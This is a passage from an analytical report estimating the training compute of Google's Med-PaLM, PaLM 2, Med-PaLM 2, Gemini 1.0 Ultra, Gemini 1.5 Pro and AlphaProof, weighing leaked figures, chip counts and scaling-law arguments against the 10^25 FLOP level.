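They don't report the compute, but these details are enough for an upper estimate. PaLM's training used texts of up to 2,048 tokens. If every example had filled that length, the medical step would have processed about 13 million tokens. The forward pass took the usual 2 FLOP per parameter, which *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) also counts for PaLM, and carrying the error back through every layer to the soft prompt took another 2. The chips could skip the remaining 2, because the model's own parameters did not change. The total is:

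4 × 540 billion × 13 million ≈ 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP

This is about 0.001% of PaLM's pretraining compute. The calculation uses all of the model's parameters, although only 1.84 million parameters were trainable. Using only the trainable parameters in the standard formula would give a result about 200,000 times too low.

Singhal and colleagues also tried three learning rates, which control the size of each adjustment, and two settings of another training parameter. If they ran all six combinations for 200 steps each, the search took up to 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 0.01% of the pretraining compute.

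As a rough check, *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on the largest Flan-PaLM took about six hours on 512 TPU v4 chips. At that pace, Med-PaLM's 200 steps would take 72 minutes. Even at peak speed, which chips never reach in practice, that would be 6 × 10^20 operations, or 0.02% of PaLM's total. Med-PaLM's batches may have been a different size, but only an enormous difference would matter.

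Med-PaLM's cumulative training compute therefore rounds to the same figure as PaLM's, about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Instruction tuning and the medical step together would have used a twentieth of the compute that the MIRI draft allows for post-training.

### What the base model contributed

The medical step took little compute but improved the model's long answers. A panel of clinicians judged that 92.6% of Med-PaLM's answers agreed with the scientific consensus, compared with 61.9% of Flan-PaLM's. In the *Nature* version of the paper, they considered 5.9% of Med-PaLM's answers potentially harmful, compared with 29.7% of Flan-PaLM's. However, Singhal and colleagues found inappropriate or incorrect content in slightly more of Med-PaLM's answers (18.7%) than Flan-PaLM's (16.1%).

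However, most of the medical knowledge seems to have come from pretraining. The paper's best-known result, 67.6% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, came from Flan-PaLM, before the medical prompt tuning. When Singhal and colleagues also tried prompt tuning for multiple-choice questions, the score was essentially unchanged at 67.2%.

They also tested the two smaller versions of PaLM on these questions. Google had trained all three sizes on the same 780 billion tokens, so the comparison shows how the score changed with pretraining compute. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%.

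| Version | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | PaLM's score | Flan-PaLM's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 3.7 × 10^22 | 25.7% | 35.4% |
| 62 billion parameters | 2.9 × 10^23 | 40.9% | 46.1% |
| 540 billion parameters | 2.5 × 10^24 | 58.9% | 60.3% |

The smallest PaLM scored barely above chance, and instruction tuning improved the larger versions much less than the next increase in size did. The largest Flan-PaLM's score rose from 60.3% to 67.6% because the researchers used more compute at run time, having the model work through each question 11 times and taking the most common answer.

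Singhal and colleagues built Med-PaLM only on the largest version, so nobody knows how well the soft prompt would have worked on a smaller one. They cite earlier research in which prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning only in larger models. A smaller base model might therefore have needed more compute for its medical tuning.

These scores are specific to PaLM's training method, which was not especially compute-efficient. Tay and colleagues took a copy of PaLM from partway through pretraining and trained it further with their short gap-filling stage. With about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP in total, it matched the finished PaLM's average score on 26 language tasks. They did not test it on medical questions, but the result suggests that Google could have built a model about as capable as PaLM with less than half the compute.

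## Med-PaLM 2 and PaLM 2

Google did not publish PaLM 2's parameter count or the number of tokens it trained on. The only specific figures were leaked to the press, and they imply about 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times PaLM's total. Google's own statements support only the conclusion that PaLM 2 used more compute than PaLM.

### The leaked figures

Google announced PaLM 2 on 10 May 2023. Its technical report described small, medium and large variants, but Google withheld "further details of model size and architecture", as Epoch AI notes in *Compute-intensive models*, a table from its database. Six days later, CNBC's *Google's newest A.I. model uses nearly five times more text data* (2023) gave the missing numbers from internal documents: 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens. A Google spokesperson declined to comment. The standard formula gives:

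6 × 340 billion × 3.6 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI lists the same total, but it applied the same formula to the same leak, so its entry isn't independent evidence. Press reports that repeated the numbers don't confirm them either. Google claimed that PaLM 2 was a smaller model than PaLM, and its technical report described the training text as significantly larger than PaLM's. Computing's *Google's new AI training data fivefold larger than predecessors* mistakenly presented the leak as casting doubt on a claim by Google to have used less training data.

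### Checking the leak against Google's statements

Google said the largest PaLM 2 model is significantly smaller than the largest PaLM but used more training compute, according to Synced's *Google’s PaLM 2 Technical Report Details the New Model Family’s Research Advances* (2023). It must therefore have fewer parameters than PaLM's 540 billion and have used more than PaLM's 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A model with 340 billion parameters passes that compute total after training on 1.24 trillion tokens, and the leaked token count is nearly three times as high.

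The leak is consistent with both statements, but so are very different figures. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion tokens would have taken 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and training one with 450 billion parameters on 9 trillion tokens would have taken 2.4 × 10^25. Google's comparison sets a maximum for the parameters but only a minimum for the compute. Google published it before the leak, so anyone inventing the leaked figures could have made them fit.

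The hardware method doesn't help much, because Epoch AI lists the chips as Google's TPU v4 but gives neither their number nor the training time. With PaLM's chip count and utilization, a run of 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP would take 109 days and one of 10^25 FLOP would take 148. Google announced Med-PaLM 2 in March 2023, eleven months after PaLM, so it had time for either run.

### Tokens per parameter

Google's *PaLM 2* page attributes the model's smaller size partly to "compute-optimal scaling", which means increasing the parameters and the training text in proportion to each other. Synced describes the proportion as roughly 1:1, meaning that a developer who doubles the parameters should also double the tokens, not that there should be one token per parameter.

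The idea of compute-optimal training comes from Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. PaLM had only 1.4 tokens per parameter. DeepMind (2022) predicted that the best use of PaLM's compute would have been a model with 140 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens. The leaked figures for PaLM 2 give 10.6 tokens per parameter, about half of Chinchilla's ratio, which could seem to contradict Google's claim that PaLM 2 was compute-optimal.

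Whether it does depends on where the number 20 comes from. Chinchilla's developers, Hoffmann and colleagues, trained over 400 models and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text. They described the results with this formula:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its training text were. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the text grows. For a fixed amount of compute, a larger N means a smaller D, so the best model balances the two terms. If α and β are equal, the balance is at the same ratio for every amount of compute:

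D / N = (B / A)^(1/α)

According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), when α is about 0.35, B must be 2.85 times A for the best ratio to be 20 tokens per parameter. In the same equation, lowering B by about a fifth, to about 2.3 times A, nearly halves the best ratio to 10.6 tokens per parameter.

B depends on the training text. *Thoughts on Chinchilla* (2023), a personal blog essay, notes that Hoffmann and colleagues claimed only the proportional growth as a general rule, not the ratio of 20. Text with fewer duplicates could have a lower best ratio, and Google says it filtered duplicate documents from PaLM 2's data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found a best ratio of 10 to 12 on two large collections of web text, with no clear change as compute increased. These experiments used other companies' data, but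 they show that 10.6 is plausible.

Google's own experiments are more directly relevant. *Thoughts on Chinchilla* describes two models from the PaLM 2 report, each trained with 10^22 FLOP. The one with 9.5 billion parameters had the lower loss, but the one with 16.1 billion did better on actual tasks. By the standard formula, they were trained on about 18.5 and 6.4 tokens per parameter, respectively. Google therefore had a reason to choose a lower ratio than the one that minimised loss, and the leaked ratio is between those of the two models.

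A ratio of 10.6 would also have wasted very little compute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected an error in the original fit of the loss formula and got a best ratio of around 20. With the corrected values, a model with the leaked figures needs only about 2% more compute than the best possible split to reach the same loss, while PaLM needed about 70% more. These percentages are rough because they extrapolate from models with up to about 16 billion parameters, but the difference between PaLM and PaLM 2 is large.

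A ratio above 20 tokens per parameter would also have been unsurprising, because Google advertised PaLM 2's lower serving cost. A model uses compute in proportion to its size for every answer, so a company with many users can save money by training a smaller model on more text than is optimal for training alone. In an example from *Thoughts on Chinchilla*, a model with 1.5 billion parameters matches the loss of one with 2.8 billion if the developer uses 16% more training compute. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that a very small model was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter.

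The ratio of tokens to parameters matters because a model with 340 billion parameters passes 10^25 FLOP at 14.4 tokens per parameter. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20, training it would take 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, released in June 2024, matches the leaked parameter count for PaLM 2, but Nvidia trained it on 9 trillion tokens, which took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Without the leak, an analyst could combine Google's comparison of PaLM 2 with PaLM and a ratio between 6.4 and 20, which would put the total anywhere from 2.5 × 10^24 to 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The leak is the only reason to place PaLM 2 below 10^25 FLOP.

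### How wrong the leak would have to be

PaLM 2's training compute would have to be 36% higher than the leaked figures imply to reach 10^25 FLOP. Rounding in the two figures could account for about 3%, and attention added only about 1% to PaLM's compute. A larger error would have to come from misinterpreting what the figures describe.

Such a mistake is less likely in the parameter count. CNBC named four sizes of PaLM 2, from Gecko to Unicorn, without saying which one the documents described. If the model with 340 billion parameters was not the largest, the largest would have needed 463 billion to pass 10^25 FLOP with the same text. Google would probably not have called a model with only 14% fewer parameters than PaLM "significantly smaller".

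The token count is easier to get wrong. CNBC reported that Google trained PaLM 2 on 3.6 trillion tokens, but that figure, which came from internal documents, might be the size of a text collection, parts of which Google used more than once. At 340 billion parameters, PaLM 2 would have passed 10^25 FLOP if Google had gone through the collection 1.4 times on average, for a total of 4.9 trillion tokens.

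The estimate could also be too high. Google withheld details of the architecture, and if PaLM 2 was a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the 340 billion parameters would count toward its training compute. Even so, if Google's comparison of the two models was accurate, PaLM 2 used more compute than PaLM, which puts it above 10^24 FLOP.

Epoch AI grades the estimate "Likely", meaning within a factor of ten either way, which is far too wide a range to show whether PaLM 2 was above or below 10^25. However, because the estimate comes from a leak, its error is unlikely to be spread evenly over that range. If the leaked documents were genuine and described the finished model, the estimate is probably within a few percent. If they described an earlier plan or a different model, it could be wrong by almost any amount that Google's comparison allows. The case for placing PaLM 2 below 10^25 therefore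 depends on one news organisation's reading of documents that nobody else has published.

### Which PaLM 2 is in Med-PaLM 2

*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu et al., 2023) names PaLM 2 as Med-PaLM 2's base model but doesn't give its size. The natural assumption is that it was the largest version, because Google had built Med-PaLM on the largest PaLM and was again trying for the best possible exam score. If so, the estimated training compute of Med-PaLM 2's base model is the full 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

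If Google built Med-PaLM 2 on a smaller version of PaLM 2, the base model's training compute was probably lower, but the difference is not publicly known. With the same 3.6 trillion tokens, the base model would have needed fewer than 46 billion parameters to stay below 10^24 FLOP. Google's comparison with PaLM applies only to the largest PaLM 2, so the minimum of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP is firm for that model but may not hold for Med-PaLM 2.

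A smaller uncertainty is that the medical team may have used a different version of PaLM 2 from the one in CNBC's documents. Google announced Med-PaLM 2 on 14 March 2023, two months before PaLM 2 itself, and kept updating PaLM 2 after its launch.

### The medical fine-tuning

Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2 itself instead of training another soft prompt. They used the method that had turned PaLM into Flan-PaLM, with about 193,000 training examples. Nearly all were multiple-choice questions: 182,822 from Indian medical entrance exams and 10,178 in the style of the US licensing exam. Only 64 were longer answers to consumers' questions, but the researchers repeated these often enough to make up a quarter of the training mixture.

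They do not give the number of training steps, so the compute requires an assumption. The Indian exam questions made up 37.5% of the mixture. If training continued until the model had seen each of them once, it processed about 488,000 examples in total. Allowing a generous 2,048 tokens for each, as in the estimate for Med-PaLM, gives about a billion tokens:

6 × 340 billion × 1 billion ≈ 2 × 10^21 FLOP

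The fine-tuning compute is about 0.03% of the leaked pretraining total. Fine-tuning would have had to last about 1,300 times as long to take Med-PaLM 2 past 10^25 FLOP, so uncertainty about the number of steps matters far less than uncertainty about PaLM 2's compute.

### What the larger base model bought

Med-PaLM 2 scored up to 86.5% on questions in the style of the US licensing exam, compared with Flan-PaLM's 67.6%. The best score came from a version fine-tuned only on that type of question. The main version reached 85.4%, partly by using more run-time compute:

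| Method | Answers generated per question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 1 | 79.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning with a vote | 11 | 83.7% |
| Ensemble refinement | 44 | 85.4% |

In ensemble refinement, the model first writes 11 answers with explanations. It then writes 33 refined answers based on those 11, and the most common result becomes the final answer. The extra 43 answers added less than six percentage points, so a single answer already gave most of the improvement over Flan-PaLM.

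Flan-PaLM's 67.6% also came from a vote among 11 answers, so 83.7% is the fairest comparison. The 16-point difference reflects both the newer base model and the medical fine-tuning, and the main results don't separate their effects. PaLM 2 also had better training data and an improved architecture, so its additional compute explains only part of the gain.

The improvement extended beyond exams. Physicians rated answers to 1,066 consumer questions and preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to those of other physicians on eight of nine criteria, including agreement with medical consensus and risk of harm. The model did worse on the ninth because its answers contained more inaccurate or irrelevant material. Singhal and colleagues caution that the physicians wrote their answers without a specific clinical scenario, and that the model's answers were often longer, which may have influenced the ratings.

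An unreleased base version of OpenAI's GPT-4, a general-purpose model, reached a similar exam score of 86.1% with only five worked examples in the prompt. Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7% in that format. Epoch AI's compute estimate for GPT-4 is nearly three times the leaked total for PaLM 2. Both compute figures are uncertain, but the comparison suggests that medical fine-tuning and extra run-time compute let Google match a model probably trained with considerably more compute.

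## Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro

Google replaced PaLM 2 with the Gemini family, which it announced on 6 December 2023. Outside estimates for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, range from 5 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly seven to twelve times the leaked total for PaLM 2. Gemini 1.5 Pro followed ten weeks later, with a much lower estimate of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. These are the last Gemini models for which Epoch AI gives figures, so estimates for the later models behind AlphaEvolve and AI co-scientist rely on them.

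### What Google disclosed about Ultra

Google's Gemini Team described how it trained the first models in a technical report, *Gemini* (2023). Google trained Ultra in more than one data centre on a large number of TPU v4 chips, the type it had used for PaLM. Google groups these chips into "SuperPods" of 4,096. Each SuperPod split the model across its chips and processed different training data, and the SuperPods combined their results over Google's network.

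The report doesn't give the number of SuperPods, the length of the run or the utilization, which the hardware method needs. It also omits Ultra's parameter count and the number of training tokens, which the standard formula needs. It gives parameter counts only for the two Nano models (1.8 billion and 3.25 billion), which run on users' devices.

Google also declined to give Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, specific details of how it had built the models. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said that Google had trained Ultra at multiple sites, with multiple clusters at each, but does not disclose the number of sites.

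These statements alone can't establish that Ultra exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Using SuperPods in more than one data centre implies at least two SuperPods, or 8,192 chips, which would need 128 days at 40% utilization to reach 10^25 FLOP. Google also called the training a significant increase in scale over PaLM 2, but it had not published PaLM 2's compute either.

Google does explain how it chose the amount of training data. For its largest models, it followed the approach of Hoffmann and colleagues, who developed Chinchilla. If this led to Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the standard formula has only one unknown, the number of parameters N:

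training compute ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

A total of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would then mean about 645 billion parameters and 12.9 trillion tokens, while 10^26 would mean about 913 billion parameters and 18.3 trillion tokens. We can't tell from the equation which pair is right, but a reliable leak of either the parameter count or the token count would allow a rough estimate. It would be rough because the approach can lead to different ratios of tokens to parameters for different data. At PaLM 2's leaked ratio of 10.6, a model with 645 billion parameters would have used about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly half of the 5 × 10^25 above.

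### Two second-hand chip counts

Estimates of Ultra's compute rely on two chip counts from subscription publications. Both counts circulate second-hand, through citations in the notes to Epoch AI's calculation.

The lower count comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. Epoch's notes cite it as saying that Google could have trained Ultra on "7+7" SuperPods, which suggests two groups of seven. Fourteen SuperPods contain 57,344 chips. Each has a peak speed of 275 trillion FLOP/s, and a 30-day month has 2.59 million seconds, so at 40% utilization the fleet performs:

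57,344 × 275 trillion × 0.4 × 2.59 million ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP per month

The higher count comes from The Information, a technology news site, which reported that Google had amassed 77,000 TPU v4 chips for Gemini. At the same utilization, these chips would perform about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP per month.

The two counts don't necessarily conflict. The Information's figure covers the whole Gemini effort, which also included smaller models and presumably a lot of experiments, so Ultra's final run may have used only some of those chips. The number of chips working at any one time was probably slightly below 57,344, because Google kept a few blocks of 64 chips in each SuperPod as spares. If it held back four of the 64 blocks in each SuperPod, the working total would be about 6% lower.

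Epoch AI's database lists 57,000 chips for Ultra in the same column as other models' published chip counts, which makes the number look more certain than it is. On its page about training cluster sizes, Epoch AI says that "precise details were not reported".

Utilization is also an assumption. Epoch used a range of 40 to 60%, which an analyst on an online forum considered too high. PaLM's 46.2% is within the range, but PaLM was not trained on this many chips across several data centres. The smaller fleet would perform 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP per month at 30% utilization and 2.5 × 10^25 at 60%.

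Interruptions complicated the hardware estimate for PaLM but matter much less for Ultra. Google reports 97% "goodput" for its largest Gemini training job, up from 85% previously, meaning that the system spent 97% of the elapsed time computing useful new steps. Google achieved this by keeping spare copies of the model in the chips' memory, so that after a hardware failure it could restart from an intact copy instead of loading an older one from storage. If Google disclosed how long the run lasted, an analyst would need to subtract only about 3% for lost time.

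### The unknown length of the run

The chip counts differ by a third, but the published totals differ by almost a factor of two. Most of the remaining difference comes from the length of the training run, for which there is no public source. The table shows how long each fleet would have needed to reach each estimate at 40% utilization.

| Estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Days with 57,344 chips | Days with 77,000 chips |
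|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, current | 5 × 10^25 | 92 | 68 |
| SemiAnalysis, June 2024 | about 7 × 10^25 | 128 | 96 |
| Forum analyst | 8 × 10^25 | 147 | 109 |
| Epoch AI, February 2024 | 9 × 10^25 | 165 | 123 |

Only Epoch's current figure comes directly from its publisher. The forum analyst read the SemiAnalysis figure off a dot on a chart. Before Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the same chart showed that model at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the actual figure was 3.8 × 10^25. Epoch's earlier estimate still appears in the background notes to a question on Metaculus, a forecasting site.

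Little independent information is available, and the forum analyst's estimate relies partly on SemiAnalysis's. The analyst divided SemiAnalysis's total by the monthly output of its 14 SuperPods to get a run of about four months, then applied that duration to The Information's 77,000 chips. This gave about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the analyst settled on 8 × 10^25 as a compromise. Because the duration was derived from SemiAnalysis's total, it isn't separate evidence for that total.

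Epoch's calculation had a similar weakness. The forum analyst found that its notes described a training run of three to six months, while its code used one to six. Using the range in the notes raised the hardware estimate from 6 × 10^25 FLOP to 10^26, the highest of the four cap levels, because the range's midpoint on a logarithmic scale rose from 2.4 months to 4.2.

Google's report gives only weak evidence of how long Ultra's training took. Google wrote that pretraining the smaller Gemini 1.0 Pro took "a matter of weeks" and a fraction of Ultra's resources, and that it expected silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip produces wrong results without warning, to affect training every week or two. Both statements suggest that Ultra's run lasted at least several weeks, but they don't show whether it took three months or six.

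When Cottier and colleagues didn't know a model's training time, they used the median of the known times, about 33 days. In that time, the two fleets would have performed 1.8 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, both less than half of Epoch's current estimate.

Cottier and colleagues also estimated Ultra's cost and power supply, but neither estimate is an independent check on its training compute. They estimated that the final run cost about $30 million in hardware depreciation and energy, less than their $40 million estimate for GPT-4. Ultra could be cheaper despite using more compute because Google designs its own chips and doesn't pay another company's retail price for them. Cottier and colleagues calculated the cost from chip-hours, which they consider accurate only to within a factor of three. They likewise estimated the cluster's power at 35 megawatts by multiplying the number of chips by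 the power each one needs.

An earlier forecast was higher than any of the totals in the table. In August 2023, before Google released the model, Patel and Nishball (2023) predicted in *Google Gemini Eats The World* that Google would exceed GPT-4's pretraining compute fivefold by the end of the year. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the forecast would be about 10^26. However, Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, so the forecast could be from 4 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. A later chart from SemiAnalysis, which Patel and Nishball write for, put Ultra at only about three times Epoch's figure for GPT-4.

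### How benchmark scores changed the estimate

Epoch's current figure of 5 × 10^25 FLOP combines the hardware calculation with an estimate based on Ultra's benchmark scores. If the hardware calculation still gave 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the benchmark-based estimate must have been below 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Google reported that Ultra scored 90.04% on MMLU, which is too near the top of the scale to indicate training compute precisely. Google also got this score by having the model write out several chains of reasoning, such as 8 or 32, and accepting the most common answer if enough of them agreed, so part of the score reflects compute used at run time rather than in training.

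The choice of training text can also raise a score. In the HellaSwag test, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. Google trained Ultra for another hundred steps on website extracts related to the test, a tiny addition to a run of this size, and its score rose to 96.0%, above the 92.3% that Google measured for GPT-4. Google concluded that results on this kind of test are sensitive to what is in the training data, and it left the improved score out of its main comparison.

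Epoch labels the estimate "Low-precision" in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP and "Speculative" in its database. The Speculative grade implies a range from 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. The hardware evidence supports a narrower range, from 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP (the smaller fleet at 30% utilization for one month) to 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP (the larger fleet at 60% utilization for six months).

Training Ultra therefore probably took more than 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilization, the smaller fleet would have passed that level in 18 days and the larger one in 14. Ultra could have stayed below it only if both chip counts were far too high. It is less certain that Ultra stayed below 10^26 FLOP, because the smaller fleet would have reached that level in six months and the larger one in four and a half.

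### The estimate for Gemini 1.5 Pro

In April 2024, two months after Gemini 1.5 Pro was announced, Epoch's *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) described the model as probably among the largest trained so far but gave no compute estimate. Epoch later estimated its training compute at 1.58 × 10^25 FLOP, below its estimates for both Gemini 1.0 Ultra and GPT-4.

The 1.5 Pro figure comes entirely from benchmark scores. Epoch's entry in *Compute-intensive models*, which refers to Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5, lists TPU v4 chips and a mixture-of-experts design. It gives no chip, parameter or token count, so even a rough hardware estimate like Ultra's isn't possible. The 14 SuperPods attributed to Ultra could have performed 1.58 × 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, so Google probably had the capacity, but it is unclear how much of it 1.5 Pro used.

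An error of a factor of 2.2, the average for imputation, would put the true figure for 1.5 Pro at 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP if the estimate is too high, or 3.5 × 10^25 if it is too low. The lower figure is below 10^25 and close to the leaked total for PaLM 2. With an error of up to a factor of five, the upper end of Epoch's error range, the true figure could be anywhere from 3.2 × 10^24 to 7.9 × 10^25.

The estimate for 1.5 Pro is only 1.58 times 10^25 FLOP, so an overestimate smaller than the average error would put the true figure below 10^25. In three of Epoch's seven published tests, imputation overestimated a model's compute by more than a factor of 1.58. If errors are equally likely in both directions and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that 1.5 Pro exceeded 10^25 FLOP is about 70%.

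The estimate may be slightly too high, because 1.5 Pro may have been more compute-efficient than the typical model in Epoch's fit. The largest overestimate in the tests, by a factor of 4.6, was for DeepSeek-V2, which is also a mixture-of-experts model. An error of that size would put 1.5 Pro at 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

Nearly all of this range is between 10^24 and 10^26, so the estimate is still useful for those two levels, but much less so for 10^25. Epoch's judgement that Gemini 2.0 Pro exceeded 10^25 is based partly on a comparison with 1.5 Pro, so some of this uncertainty applies to it too.

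### Why the later model has the lower estimate

Gemini 1.5 Pro was the later and generally more capable model, yet its estimated training compute is less than a third of Ultra's. This may be partly because Google needed less compute to reach the same level of performance. But if the compute required falls threefold a year, it would have fallen by only about a fifth in the ten weeks between the two announcements. Announcement dates are a poor guide to when Google developed each model, however. Patel and Nishball reported in August 2023 that the next iteration of Gemini was already in training, more than three months before Google announced the first.

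The mixture-of-experts design could explain a larger reduction, because only the active parameters count toward training compute. Without parameter counts for 1.5 Pro or Ultra, nobody outside Google can calculate how much the design reduced compute.

Some of the difference comes from how Epoch estimated each model. An imputation curve always assigns more compute to a higher score, so if Epoch had used the same curves for both models, the one with better scores would have the higher estimate. Ultra's estimate is higher because Epoch also used the second-hand chip counts and an assumed training duration. If the hardware estimate is right, Ultra used several times as much compute as the models in Epoch's later fit would have needed for similar scores. If the run was much shorter than Epoch assumed, the true difference between Ultra and 1.5 Pro could be small.

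The error ranges also overlap. The upper end for 1.5 Pro, 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP, is well above Epoch's figure for Ultra, so the two figures alone do not show that 1.5 Pro took less compute to train. They also do not show whether training compute generally rises or falls from one Gemini model to the next.

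## AlphaProof: a small prover and a large translator

Google built AlphaProof from a small prover and a much larger translator. The prover, which searches for proofs in Lean, has 3 billion parameters. Training it probably took between 3 × 10^23 and 9 × 10^23 FLOP if Google used TPU v4 chips, and possibly more if it used newer ones. The translator, a version of Gemini, turned mathematical problems written in natural language into Lean statements for the prover's training. If Gemini's training is included, the total is probably above 10^25 FLOP, nearly all of it from Gemini.

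### How the prover works

A Lean proof is a series of steps called tactics. Each tactic takes a goal, which is a statement that still needs a proof, and either proves it or replaces it with other goals. In a proof by induction, for example, one tactic splits a goal about all natural numbers into two goals, one for zero and one for the step from each number to the next. Lean checks every tactic as soon as the prover tries it.

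AlphaProof treats proving a theorem in Lean as a game in which tactics are the moves. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes an open system that closely follows AlphaProof's search method. One network both proposes tactics and estimates how many more steps a proof will need. The search program follows the most promising branch of tactics so far, gets new tactics from the network, runs them in Lean and discards the invalid ones. It then uses the network's estimates to update the scores along the branch, and starts again.

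When a tactic splits a goal, every part needs its own proof. The program therefore scores the split by its hardest part, according to *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by co-author Julian Schrittwieser. During training, the network learns from each proof that Lean accepts, which helps it prove harder statements.

Google probably chose such a small model because the network has to run many times for a single proof, and searching with a large one would take a lot of compute. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, gives a size of 3 billion parameters for a slightly improved version of the system that competed in the 2024 contest.

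### Pretraining the prover

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues described AlphaProof's training in *Nature* in November 2025. According to second-hand accounts of their article, Google pretrained the prover on 300 billion tokens, went through them about 50 times, and passed 12 trillion tokens through the prover's encoder. The standard formula gives:

6 × 3 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP

This is an upper limit because the prover's encoder and decoder process different tokens. The encoder processes the input, such as the current goal, and the decoder writes the output, such as the next tactic. Only the encoder processes the 12 trillion tokens. If it has half of the 3 billion parameters, its share of the compute is 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

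The decoder's share is smaller. Fifty passes over 300 billion tokens make 15 trillion, which leaves 3 trillion after the encoder's 12 trillion. If the decoder processed those, it added:

6 × 1.5 billion × 3 trillion ≈ 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP

The total is then about 1.35 × 10^23 FLOP. This assumes that the parameters are split evenly between the encoder and decoder, but the total stays above 10^23 FLOP as long as the encoder has more than about 28% of them.

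This is an unusual amount of training for such a small model. The prover processed 15 trillion tokens, counting about 50 passes over the same data. That is 5,000 tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. The extra training makes sense for a model that has to run on little compute.

Kripner and Straka list only 10 TPU-days for AlphaProof's "base training", which conflicts with these figures. A TPU-day is one chip running for one day. Even at the peak speed of the fast chip they assume, 10 TPU-days would provide 7.9 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/170 of what the pretraining required.

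The 10 TPU-days more likely describe the next stage, in which Google fine-tuned the prover on human-written Lean proofs. There are few such proofs. Kripner and Straka extracted 287,000 proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Even at a generous 1,000 tokens per step, training a 3-billion-parameter model on them once would take about 5 × 10^18 FLOP. Ten TPU-days would allow at least four passes on TPU v4 chips at 10% utilization, so the figure is plausible for that stage.

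If the 10 TPU-days did cover all the pretraining, the token counts would have to be wrong, and almost all of the prover's training compute would come from reinforcement learning.

### The main reinforcement learning

Kripner and Straka give 80,000 TPU-days for the main reinforcement learning, again second-hand from the *Nature* article. Google DeepMind says that this training ran for weeks before the contest and that the prover proved or disproved millions of problems during it. The two statements are consistent, since one SuperPod of 4,096 TPU v4 chips would finish 80,000 TPU-days in just under 20 days.

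To convert TPU-days into FLOP, we need to know the type of chip and its utilization, and neither is public. With TPU v4 chips at their peak speed of 275 trillion FLOP/s, the calculation is:

80,000 × 86,400 × 275 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP

At 40% utilization, the result is 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and at 10% it is 1.9 × 10^23.

The TPU v4 is a reasonable assumption because Google had used it to train PaLM and the first Gemini models. Kripner and Straka instead assume the newer TPU v6e, which has a peak speed of 918 trillion FLOP/s, 3.3 times that of the TPU v4. With that chip, the reinforcement learning would have taken 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilization and 6.3 × 10^23 at 10%. *Formal Conjectures* mentions AlphaProof running on TPU v6e chips, but only for experiments done long after the contest, so it is not evidence of what Google used in 2024.

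Utilization was probably well below the usual range for pretraining, as it tends to be in reinforcement learning. The prover generates its tactics one token at a time, and the search cannot continue down a branch until Lean has checked the latest tactic. Lean runs on ordinary processors, so the AI chips may be idle while it checks a tactic.

NanoProof gives some idea of how little of the work is learning in the usual sense. Its reinforcement learning lasted 45 hours on four AMD accelerators, which could have performed 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP in that time at peak speed. In each of 100 rounds, the program updated the network twice, using 256 examples each time. That makes 51,200 examples. If each had 768 tokens, the length used in NanoProof's pretraining, updating its one billion parameters took:

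6 × 1 billion × 51,200 × 768 ≈ 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP

This is about 0.1% of what the chips could have done. The rest of the time, they were searching for proofs or idle. Google's engineers may have kept their chips much busier than a university team with one small machine, and AlphaProof may have updated its network more often. But search must also have taken up much of AlphaProof's 80,000 TPU-days, so an estimate that assumes 40% utilization is more likely to be too high than too low.

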